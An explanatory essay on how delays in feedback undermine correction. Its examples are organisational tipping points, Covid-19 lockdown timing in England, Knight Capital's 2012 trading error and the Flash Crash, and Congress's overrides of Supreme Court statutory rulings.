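Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, modelled a problem that can grow by itself, unlike the plant manager's mistake or the shortage of beer. They studied interruptions, meaning familiar events that break into existing plans and procedures. An organisation in their model offsets the effect of a growing number of interruptions up to a point, but amplifies it once too many have accumulated. The tipping point depends on the quantity of interruptions, and none of them has to be new or unusual.

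Suppose a team receives ten interruptions a day and resolves them at a rate that rises in proportion to its backlog, reaching 14 a day when 20 are waiting. Beyond 20, each additional item lowers the rate by 0.2 a day, because people lose time switching between tasks and make more mistakes. The backlog normally stays at about 14 items.

At a backlog of 40, the team resolves ten items a day. It resolves slightly more with 39 waiting and recovers, but with 41 waiting it resolves only 9.8, so the backlog grows and slows the team further. The excess over 40 then compounds at 20 per cent a day, doubling about every 3.5 days, and after about 20 days the team resolves nothing. A normally loaded team would stay just below the tipping point after a burst of 25 additional interruptions, but a burst of 27 would push it over.

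For several days, a backlog of 41 looks much the same as one of 39. If a manager can bring in enough help to resolve two more items a day, the help must start before the backlog reaches 50, which happens between 11 and 12 days after it was 41. If the team can turn away all new interruptions, it can clear any backlog below 90, so it has longer to act.

Morrison and Rudolph applied the model to hospital emergency departments, where a vicious cycle of this kind could quickly cause normal routines to collapse. Both studies drew on case studies of organisational disasters. Those cases make the mechanism plausible, but a hospital cannot use a simulation to determine how many interruptions its own staff can handle.

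### Evidence from real firms

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and laboratory games, where researchers know the true delay and the best strategy. In a real firm, usually nobody knows either. Rahmandad and colleagues describe a real case that resembles the plant manager's mistake. Repenning and Sterman found managers at a manufacturing company who had come to believe that workers were lazy and that process improvement didn't work. Managers could hold such beliefs for years even when they were false, because pressuring workers brought immediate results. But this fieldwork inspired the model, so it isn't an independent test of it.

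Rahmandad's *Three essays on modeling dynamic organizational processes* (2005) includes case studies of software development at a large firm that come closer to combining delay with a tipping point. Teams adjusted their workload to what seemed manageable, but the extra work from released products and the underlying code became visible only later. That work could then overwhelm them and force them into firefighting, in which urgent repairs displace planned work.

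Sterman compared the behaviour of beer game players with American industrial production from 1947 to 1987. Production of consumer goods typically deviated from its trend by about 6 per cent, and production of materials, further up the supply chain, by 10 per cent. This matches the pattern in the game but doesn't establish the cause. Firms can also amplify swings through sensible decisions, such as ordering in large batches, stocking up during price promotions, or asking for more than they need when goods are scarce.

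Sterman thought it implausible that real managers forget what they have ordered. He suspected that the problem arises in markets with many competitors, such as commercial construction, where each firm knows its own projects but not how much the others are building. Firms would then neglect outstanding orders because they lack information, which is a different problem from the one in the laboratory.

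### Whether better information helps

In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue and colleagues tested whether uncertain demand had caused the swings in the beer game. They told all players that customers would buy four cases every week, displayed this on every screen and checked that everyone had understood it. The game began in balance, so each player only had to order four cases a week. None of the ten teams stayed close to that. The factories' largest weekly orders averaged 215 cases, excluding two teams with extreme results. The median player took only 8 per cent of outstanding orders into account.

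Neglect was only part of the explanation. Some players wrote afterwards that they knew four cases was the best order but didn't trust their teammates to know it. They ordered more as protection, and the extra orders disturbed a system that had been in balance.

In a second experiment, the researchers publicly explained the best ordering policy, including the need to count outstanding orders. The median standard deviation of orders fell from 15.7 to 5.4 cases. Yet the median player still counted only 10 per cent of outstanding orders. The share of a shortfall that players ordered each week fell from 47 to 28 per cent. Players seem to have made their orders more stable mainly by responding less strongly to shortfalls, without learning to keep track of corrections already under way.

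The researchers also replaced the other three players with computers that followed the best policy, and told the remaining person about this. These people's orders varied less than those of retailers in the first experiment, who had faced the same steady demand, but most still gave too little weight to outstanding orders. In a final experiment, a starting stock of 12 cases reduced the swings without any explanation of the policy. Players who wanted protection against their teammates already had it, so they didn't need to place the large orders that set off the swings.

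Another replication, *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, confirmed that players ignore outstanding orders but found them less reckless than Sterman's rule implies. They aimed for more stock than they needed but limited how much they changed their orders, which made the system more stable.

A survey of such experiments, *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, suggests sharing data on stocks and sales, and shortening the delays in ordering and shipping. Shorter delays work even if people keep ignoring outstanding orders. Given the limit on α × τ, a player who ignores them can respond twice as strongly if deliveries take half as long.

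Experience is a less dependable remedy. Rahmandad and Gary compared experienced managers with members of the general public and found that longer delays drew both groups towards strategies with quick returns. The managers were more confident in their prior views, and when those views didn't fit the simulated firm, the managers did worse than people without their experience.

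## Epidemic control: late action against exponential growth

An epidemic is a compounding error, and researchers can estimate how fast it grew and how late the response came from test results, hospital admissions and deaths. They have done this in detail for Covid-19 in England in March 2020, when cases doubled about three times before anyone could see whether a new measure had worked.

### When isolating the sick is enough

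The simplest correction in an outbreak is to isolate people who fall ill, but this comes too late for anyone they infected before they had symptoms. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) describes when isolation is still enough. The paper followed the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease that killed at least 800 people in 2003 before health authorities contained it.

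Their condition uses two quantities. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population without immunity. The other quantity, θ, is the share of these infections that happens before symptoms appear, or that comes from people who never have any. If health workers isolate every patient as soon as symptoms start, each infected person still infects θ × R₀ others. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below one, so isolation alone works if

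θ < 1/R₀

If isolation prevents only a share ε of the infections that would occur after symptoms start, each person infects on average R₀ × (1 − ε + εθ) others, and this number has to be below one for the epidemic to shrink.

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues estimated an R₀ of 2 to 4 and a θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, below 11 per cent. Even at the top of both ranges, perfect isolation leaves only 0.44 new infections per case, and isolation that is 85 per cent effective is just enough to control the outbreak. For pandemic influenza they estimated a θ of 30 to 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, even perfect isolation fails once R₀ reaches 2. Data from a boarding school outbreak showed only that influenza's R₀ was below 21, so isolation alone might still control a mild strain. But they expected influenza to be very difficult to control even with 90 per cent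 effective quarantine and contact tracing.

Any delay in isolating patients raises θ, because they infect more people in the meantime. In Hong Kong, SARS patients continued to take two days or more to reach hospital. The delay did limited damage because the amount of virus they carried did not peak until five to ten days after symptoms began. People with influenza are infectious for three or four days, so a two-day delay would take up at least half of that time.

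*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated an R₀ of 2.8 for Covid-19 in England. At that value, isolation alone could have worked only if θ was below 36 per cent. In March 2020 nobody knew whether it was. Estimates of transmission before symptoms varied widely, according to *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021).

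### England in March 2020

England's first known Covid-19 death was on 5 March. From 13 March the government told people with symptoms to stay at home. On 16 March it advised household quarantine and social distancing, and on 20 March it closed pubs and restaurants. It announced a full lockdown on the evening of 23 March.

Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed cases in the UK were growing at a rate of about 0.24 a day, doubling in just under three days. On average, symptoms appeared 4.85 days after infection, and patients who needed hospital treatment went to hospital 5.14 days later. Since 13 March the UK had tested people with symptoms only if they needed hospital treatment, so most confirmed cases entered the figures nine or ten days after infection. The delay ratio was therefore about 3, so cases could grow eightfold before a new measure had any visible effect.

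Confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for about nine days after 13 March, rising roughly eightfold, before the growth slowed. Case numbers depend partly on how many people are tested, but Italian hospital and intensive care admissions had also doubled every two to three days.

Deaths give an even later signal. Knock and colleagues estimated that about 1 per cent of people infected early in the epidemic died. If death comes three weeks after infection, the first death, on 5 March, would imply about 100 infections in mid-February. Seven more doublings would have turned these into nearly 13,000 by the day of the death. A single death is weak evidence, and some early infections came from abroad, so the true number could have been very different. The lockdown came 18 days after the first death, so the whole delay from the infection that caused it would be about 39 days, or 13 doubling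 times at the unchecked rate.

Until 20 March, the consensus in SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, was that cases doubled every five to six days. At that rate, cases grow only about threefold in nine days. SAGE quickly revised its estimate after two independent analyses, one by Pellis and colleagues, put the doubling time at three days.

On 23 March Pellis and colleagues reported the nine-day delay to the government's modelling committee. They warned that demand for hospital and intensive care beds would probably exceed the health service's limits even if the government acted at once. Nobody could yet tell whether closing the pubs had worked, so the government had to decide on the lockdown from a forecast. Waiting to find out would have taken about six more days, and if the closures hadn't worked, the epidemic would have doubled twice more in that time.

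A lockdown reduces the number of people each infected person meets, so it works on a large epidemic as well as on a small one. By mid-April the lockdown had brought the reproduction number down to 0.68, according to Knock and colleagues. Acting late led to more deaths, but it didn't make the epidemic impossible to reverse, as it could have if the correction had been limited in size. Hospital capacity is limited, however, and Pellis and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of beds would have gained only three days.

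### What a week's delay cost

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, found that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. This estimate comes from the model by Knock and colleagues.

The model divides the population of each of seven English regions by age and treats care home residents and staff as separate groups. Susceptible people become infected and infectious, then recover or die, some of them in hospital. The researchers fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds and tests, including antibody tests. Then they changed the lockdown date and ran the model again.

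| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

If infections had doubled every 2.9 days right up to the lockdown, they would have grown more than fivefold in a week. In the model, deaths increase less, by a factor of 1.9 in the first week of delay and 2.7 in the second. One likely reason is that the measures before the lockdown had already slowed transmission. Another is that infections in care homes, which accounted for an estimated 28 per cent of deaths by August, continued to rise during the lockdown.

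The epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than elsewhere, so the same date also came at a later stage there. A further week's delay would have raised deaths by an estimated 117 per cent in London and by 248 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire, where the epidemic was less advanced and more could still be prevented.

Starting the lockdown earlier would have been much more effective than extending it. Knock and colleagues estimated that a two-week extension would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December. But they warned that an earlier start could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came sooner. The figure of 23,000 deaths prevented therefore applies up to July, not necessarily to the whole epidemic.

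Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, made a similar calculation using a model of many connected local populations. They used reported infections, deaths and data on people's movements to estimate how transmission changed in each county from 15 March to 3 May, then simulated the same measures at earlier dates. Lab Manager's *The impact of social distancing during COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the simulations produced 32,335 fewer deaths by 3 May when the measures began one week earlier, and 59,351 fewer when they began two weeks earlier. According to a Johns Hopkins review, the preprint estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented 54 per cent of deaths, with a range of 44 to 64 per cent.

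In Germany, the estimates in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* imply that infections initially doubled every 2.4 days, or grew about fourfold in five days. According to the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, moving the restrictions by five days in that model changed total cases at least threefold. The percentages differ between countries, but in all three models a delay of a week or less had a large effect.

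### Whether people had already changed their behaviour

People may start avoiding each other before the government orders them to. If so, infections would have fallen somewhat without a lockdown, and a model that attributes the whole fall to the order will overstate what an earlier order would have achieved.

Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, tested this by rebuilding the English model. Knock and colleagues had let the trend in transmission change only at 12 fixed dates, including 16, 23 and 25 March. Wood and Wit replaced this with a smooth curve that could bend at any time. They also corrected the assumed times from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to hospital. In their version, the reproduction number probably fell below one some days before the lockdown, and new infections were already falling substantially. They concluded that the original model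 was not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date.

This result is compatible with the rising case numbers. Cases confirmed on 22 March mostly reflected infections from around 13 March, so infections could have peaked before the peak was visible in the data.

Wood and Wit kept much of the original model's structure, including parts they criticised, and presented their result as conditional on that structure. They noted that more direct reconstructions of infections had also found an early decline, but they did not claim that lockdowns had no effect.

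The dispute reached the Inquiry in February 2026, when the Office for Statistics Regulation questioned the Inquiry's claim that modelling had "established" the 23,000 figure (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the word was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which he said rested on all the evidence. His letter also reports that Neil Ferguson, a co-author of the model, had answered the objection by confirming to the regulator that the model took account of voluntary restrictions in the week before the lockdown, although the published paper had not made this clear.

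The model's results support Ferguson, since a week would have made much more difference if growth had continued unchecked. But the model could allow for voluntary restrictions and still get their size or timing wrong. If Wood and Wit are right, Knock and colleagues credited the lockdown with some of the decline that earlier measures and voluntary caution had caused.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the estimates assume an earlier fall in contacts or only an earlier order. If people had reduced their contacts a week earlier for any reason, the growth rate alone implies that many fewer would have died. The American estimate is mostly of this kind, because it assumes an earlier fall in transmission that includes the effect of voluntary changes. The effect of an earlier order is harder to estimate, because it depends on what people would have done without one and whether they would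 have obeyed it when fewer people had died. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that their model simplified public adherence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* suggests that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

Voluntary caution is also delayed. People who stay at home because they hear about deaths are responding to infections from weeks earlier.

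### Getting evidence sooner

Faster testing lets a government respond earlier and more strongly. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated an epidemic that started with 100 exposed people and a government that adjusted restrictions to measured cases. Case counts were 14 days old with hospital tests and two days old with rapid public tests. The shorter delay reduced total cases by 80 per cent, even though restrictions were 6.7 per cent lighter on average. It also let the government react more than twice as strongly to a given number of cases. A longer delay requires a weaker reaction to the same measurement, as it does when someone balances a stick.

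For a new disease, such tests may not exist yet. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that when an epidemic grows as fast as Covid-19 did at first, there is effectively no time to learn about it before deciding. Decision makers can wait for more information only after strong measures have suppressed transmission. A lockdown can therefore serve as a halt, but it is expensive, and Wood and Wit warned that economic shocks also shorten lives. They cited an estimate of at least 9 million life years lost in the UK after the 2008 crisis, compared with about 3 million for a minimally mitigated Covid epidemic. They did not claim to know how many life years would be lost to the lockdowns.

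The delay matters again when restrictions end, because new infections can build up for days while confirmed cases are still falling. In England the reproduction number was above one in every region by mid-August 2020. The government limited gatherings to six people on 14 September and introduced local restrictions a month later. Knock and colleagues found that these measures were not enough to stop the growth. A second national lockdown began on 5 November.

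## Automated trading: losses faster than human supervision

On 1 August 2012 a software error cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight's computers kept placing unwanted orders while the staff looked for the cause, and the losses added up without growing exponentially.

### How Knight's order router failed

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares, part of it through an automatic router. For each customer order, called the parent, the router sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent.

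The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for retail investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for the router to take part. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would then have sent child orders indefinitely if anything had activated it. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

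Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight had almost an hour and a half in which it could have found the fault before it caused any losses. At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, orders for early trading caused one of the firm's systems to send automatic e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

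After the opening, 212 parent orders activated Power Peg. They led to 4 million executions, about 19,000 per parent order and 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

Most of the delay came from diagnosing the problem. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the positions appeared in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, and nobody could quickly tell which source was responsible. The monitoring program displayed no limits and sent no automatic warnings. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so the error made its measurements less accurate.

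In one attempt at a repair, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault, but here it left the old code in place, so the flag began to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Like the plant manager who gave up on his improvement programme, the staff had made a correction in the wrong direction.

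### Ten million dollars a minute

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. The true rate must have varied, and it probably rose when the other seven servers began sending orders too. Knight's own orders also moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. But losing money did not make the servers send orders faster, so the loss was much closer to steady accumulation than to compounding.

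At the average rate, a firm that could afford to lose $100 million would have had just under ten minutes to stop the losses. The SEC reported that the incident caused Knight "significant net capital problems", and according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013) it almost bankrupted the company. Within a week Knight had to raise $400 million from outside investors, about what it had lost in 39 minutes at that rate.

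Stopping the router after half the time would have saved roughly half the money. Even when losses don't compound, a correction loop fails if the delay multiplied by the rate of loss is more than the firm can absorb.

Knight's account for unmatched trades had a position limit of $2 million, counting purchases and sales together. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit in less than a second. The limit could have stopped the trading then, faster than any person could have reacted, but Knight had not connected it to the router, and orders continued to go out. A person who disconnected the router after one minute would still have kept the loss to around $10 million.

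Knight had recently survived a loss of about that size. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a step to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for not examining whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC also found that Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but none for the router, and no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The technology staff therefore tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. Disconnecting the router, which carried at least 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares, would have interrupted service to customers but cost far less than leaving it running.

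### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

Automated trading can also produce errors that reinforce themselves. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in 20 minutes (FOW, *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*), then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

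That afternoon a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. High volume normally means that there are many buyers, but part of this volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

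It is less certain how much of the crash that one program explains. The joint report gave it a central place, but Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, had earlier attributed the crash to a number of factors (*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*). The two accounts agree more on the mechanism than on the trigger, because a market in which selling causes more selling can start to fall for several reasons.

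At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The pause came exactly at the day's lowest E-mini price, according to a study from the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

Automated traders can cancel or replace an order many times in five seconds, which is too short a time for a committee to act. According to IFM, participants could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none of them. Buyers could therefore return before anyone could sell to them. The pause was also meant to stop a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The pause breaks the chain because, without trades, there are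 no new prices to trigger more sales.

The pause stopped the error from growing and gave willing buyers time to bring in the money to correct it. It could work because nothing had happened to the American economy at 2:45 to justify such prices. A market that is falling because of bad news will go on falling after a pause. A five-second pause would not have rescued Knight either. It would have saved the firm about $850,000, and Power Peg would then have continued as before.

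A single recovery after a pause is weak evidence that the pause caused it, since prices may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers. Trading in individual shares makes the explanation more plausible. The stock exchanges had no comparable pause in force, and trading there became more disorderly after the E-mini had stopped falling. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in all share and share-derivative markets. It had an interest in promoting its own safeguard, but the events are consistent with its argument that a halt protects only the market that has one.

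### Limits before, during and after an order

Regulators responded with controls at several stages. Some check an order before it leaves the firm, when the feedback delay is practically zero. A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be erroneous or duplicates. The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

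In the European Union, the current guidance is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator. Firms must in principle apply five limits to every instrument they trade by algorithm:

- a price collar, which rejects orders too far from the market price
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum volume for each order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange
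- a throttle on strategies that execute repeatedly

A trader must not be able to override these limits alone, or get around them by splitting a large order into small ones. ESMA recommends additional warnings at lower thresholds, which a trader may dismiss. It also expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order, to stop loops. Knight's router lacked this check. Limits on single orders would have done little at Knight, because the damage came from the number of small orders.

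A kill switch lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. It can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought before using one. Someone also has to decide to use the switch, unless the firm links it to an automatic limit. ESMA expects firms that rent their trading software to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

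Circuit breakers halt trading for everyone. Soon after the Flash Crash, the head of the SEC told Congress that the agency was working with the exchanges to pause trading in a single share if its price moved beyond a set limit. Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to restore order. FOW reported that an advisory committee to both regulators made 14 recommendations, including extending the temporary measures. The United States also has breakers for the whole stock market. For most of the trading day, falls of 7 and 13 per cent in the S&P 500 each stop trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

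### Whether traders rush to beat the halt

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they can speed up the fall they are supposed to interrupt. An investor who expects trading to stop after a 7 per cent fall may sell at 6 per cent for fear of being unable to sell later. If many investors do this, the price reaches the limit sooner, or reaches a limit it would otherwise have missed. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) set out the theory, showing that traders may bring their trades forward and so make a halt more likely.

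In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on the first day and again on the fourth day, when it reached the second limit within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the mechanism. The two limits were so close together that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. But Chinese investors were already nervous about the economy and the currency, and prices might have fallen as far without the breaker.

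*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, used a model of a market with a breaker to separate these influences. In the model, prices fluctuate much more as they approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely, and the paper reports market data that support this prediction. It concludes that breakers can make investors better off when much of the trading is irrational speculation, and worse off when people trade mainly to share risks.

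Experience in the United States has been more favourable. The 7 per cent limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. The halts did not end the decline. On 16 March, one of the four days, the S&P 500 closed about 12 per cent down. This is only weak evidence against them, since a halt is meant to make trading orderly and cannot undo bad news. It is therefore hard to judge a halt's effect from whether prices fall or recover afterwards.

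The design of a trading halt probably matters more than the principle of halting. The E-mini pause lasted five seconds, so a trader lost little by being locked in, and it was hard to anticipate because it depended on the state of the order book. The Chinese limits were public and close together, and reaching the second one closed the market until the next day.

### Controls in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten firms that trade with their own money and judged the pre-trade controls adequate at all ten. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. The review found weaknesses in the procedures around the controls. Some firms had outdated policies or had not clearly assigned responsibility for the limits, and some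 compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the limits worked. Some firms also lacked formal procedures for installing new algorithms, the step at which Knight's trouble had begun. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) states that the regulator required attestations, or formal assurances of improvement, from two firms.

After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU. Most firms had them, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA also warned that small adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a large, untested change, particularly where firms use artificial intelligence. ESMA's guidance is not binding, but many of the rules it explains are legally binding.

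The FCA found that firms generally introduced new algorithms slowly, and that some began with small pilot trades in the real market and examined the results closely. This limits how much an undetected fault can cost per minute. Knight had also proceeded in stages, adding servers over several days. But the retail programme did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the servers would handle its orders. The first real test took place on all eight at once.

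## Congress correcting the Supreme Court's reading of statutes

When the US Supreme Court decides what a federal statute means, lower courts must follow that reading in every later case it covers. People who lose as a result complain to members of Congress or to a government agency. If enough members agree, Congress can pass an override, a statute that changes the result or the consequences of the Court's decision. Judges and lawyers then have to notice the override and apply it, and the whole process usually takes years.

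No higher court can correct the Supreme Court's mistakes, but the Justices can overrule their own earlier decisions. They are especially reluctant to do so when the decision interprets a statute, because they expect Congress to fix any mistake. Justice Louis Brandeis gave this reason in 1932, and the Court repeated in a 2015 patent case, Kimble v. Marvel, that "Congress can correct any mistake it sees". *The Conscious Congress*, by Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo, describes this as the best defence of the Court's reluctance. But if Congress fails to act, this reluctance may let a bad reading survive even after many judges have come to doubt it.

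In what follows, an error is a reading of a statute that a later Congress rejects. The Court may still have read the statute correctly, because the members who pass an override may want a different policy from the one the original Congress enacted.

### From the decision to the override

Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, tried to find every override from those years. An earlier study by Eskridge had relied on congressional committee reports and found 121 overridden decisions up to 1990. The new study also used Westlaw, a legal database that marks decisions superseded by later statutes. The researchers checked each lead from Westlaw and found that about half were not overrides. In total, they found 286 overrides of 275 decisions.

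| Date of override | Number of overrides | Median years after the decision | Average years after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 68 | 3.81 | 10.76 |
| 1980s | 75 | 4.44 | 10.50 |
| 1990s | 104 | 4.69 | 9.28 |
| 2000s | 28 | 7.84 | 20.93 |
| All, 1967–2011 | 286 | 4.64 | 11.39 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because Congress occasionally overrides a very old decision. In 2005 it partly replaced the rule from an 1806 decision about which lawsuits between citizens of different states belong in federal court. Without that decision and another from 1889, the average for the 2000s falls to about ten years.

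Most of these intervals overstate the feedback delay, because they start at the Court's decision and the error often starts later. Christiansen and Eskridge classify about two-thirds of the overrides as policy updates, in which Congress replaced a rule without much criticism of the Court. A reading can suit its time and become a problem only decades later, when technology or political values have changed. The 199-year interval for the 1806 decision, for example, does not mean that anyone was trying to correct it for that long.

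The delay is easier to measure when Congress thought the Court had been wrong from the start. For overrides meant mainly to correct a bad interpretation, the median delay was just under two and a half years and the average was four years. The Court held in General Electric v. Gilbert (1976) that an employer's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex, and Congress overrode the decision in 1978. Congress also responded in 1978 to United Air Lines v. McMann, a 1977 decision on forced retirement, and in 1982 to City of Mobile v. Bolden, a 1980 decision on voting rights.

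A veto can delay even a quick override. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 overrode twelve decisions, eight of them less than two and a half years old. Congress had passed an earlier version in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it.

*Explaining the incidence and timing of congressional responses* (Hettinger and Zorn, 2005) examined whether Congress overrides a decision separately from when it does so. Features of the case were important in whether an override came, while political conditions in Congress and the Court dominated its timing. If so, the worst errors aren't necessarily corrected fastest. A person balancing a stick responds sooner or more strongly when it leans further, but Congress may not correct a harmful reading until after an election.

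### Decisions that Congress leaves alone

The median of 4.64 years covers only decisions that Congress overrode. Hettinger and Zorn point out that the Court has the last word on most decisions. Congress was content with some of those results, but many members may have disliked others without ever passing a bill. A measure of the whole loop would have to include those failures, which were never corrected.

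According to *Overrides* (Nourse, 2014), before Congress can override a decision, public pressure, an interest group or one determined member must get the issue onto its crowded agenda. The bill then needs support from both parties, because it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. Nourse warns judges not to assume that Congress will respond just because it could, or because they have asked it to.

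Her warning applies even more to lower courts, whose decisions attract far less attention than the Supreme Court's. Congress can't deliberately correct a reading it doesn't know about. Christiansen and Eskridge studied only Supreme Court decisions, and Nourse expects that the share overridden would be far lower if the count included all federal courts.

Federal agencies often help Congress override the Court's decisions. Judges and members of Congress don't discuss decisions with each other directly, and doing so would be considered unethical. But an agency that loses a case can call committee staff, testify at hearings and help draft a bill. The Justice Department or another agency was noticeably involved in 70 per cent of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied, and its view prevailed in three-quarters of those.

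A problem can last for decades when nobody takes on this role. The researchers describe the Court's decisions on ERISA, the main federal pension law, as impractical and inconsistent, but Congress had done nothing to clarify them. They suggest that the banks and unions interested in the law had offset each other's political influence, and that no legislator had wanted to work on such a dull and complicated subject.

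Congress also corrects fewer decisions than it used to. It overrode 86 between 1991 and 1999, but the number dropped sharply after 1998. In 1995 and 1996, it overrode 23 decisions about the 19 statutes that account for much of the Court's work, compared with only 12 in the dozen years after 1998. The legal scholar Richard Hasen blames growing polarisation. Christiansen and Eskridge reply that the 1990s were more polarised than the 1980s and still produced more overrides. They give more weight to Congress's shift in priorities towards terrorism, taxes and economic crises, where courts matter less. On either account, the time and votes available in Congress limit how many old misreadings it can correct, and its other business requires both too.

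Hasen and James Buatti also objected that many of the counted overrides were inadvertent, because Congress had shown no sign that it knew of the decision. Christiansen and colleagues answer that a sponsor may have political reasons not to mention the Court, and that the number of overrides shows which branch has the final say, whatever members of Congress were thinking. That is a good reason to count every override when measuring power, but a weaker one when measuring feedback, since a Congress that changes a rule by accident hasn't noticed an error. The full count may therefore overstate how responsive the feedback loop is.

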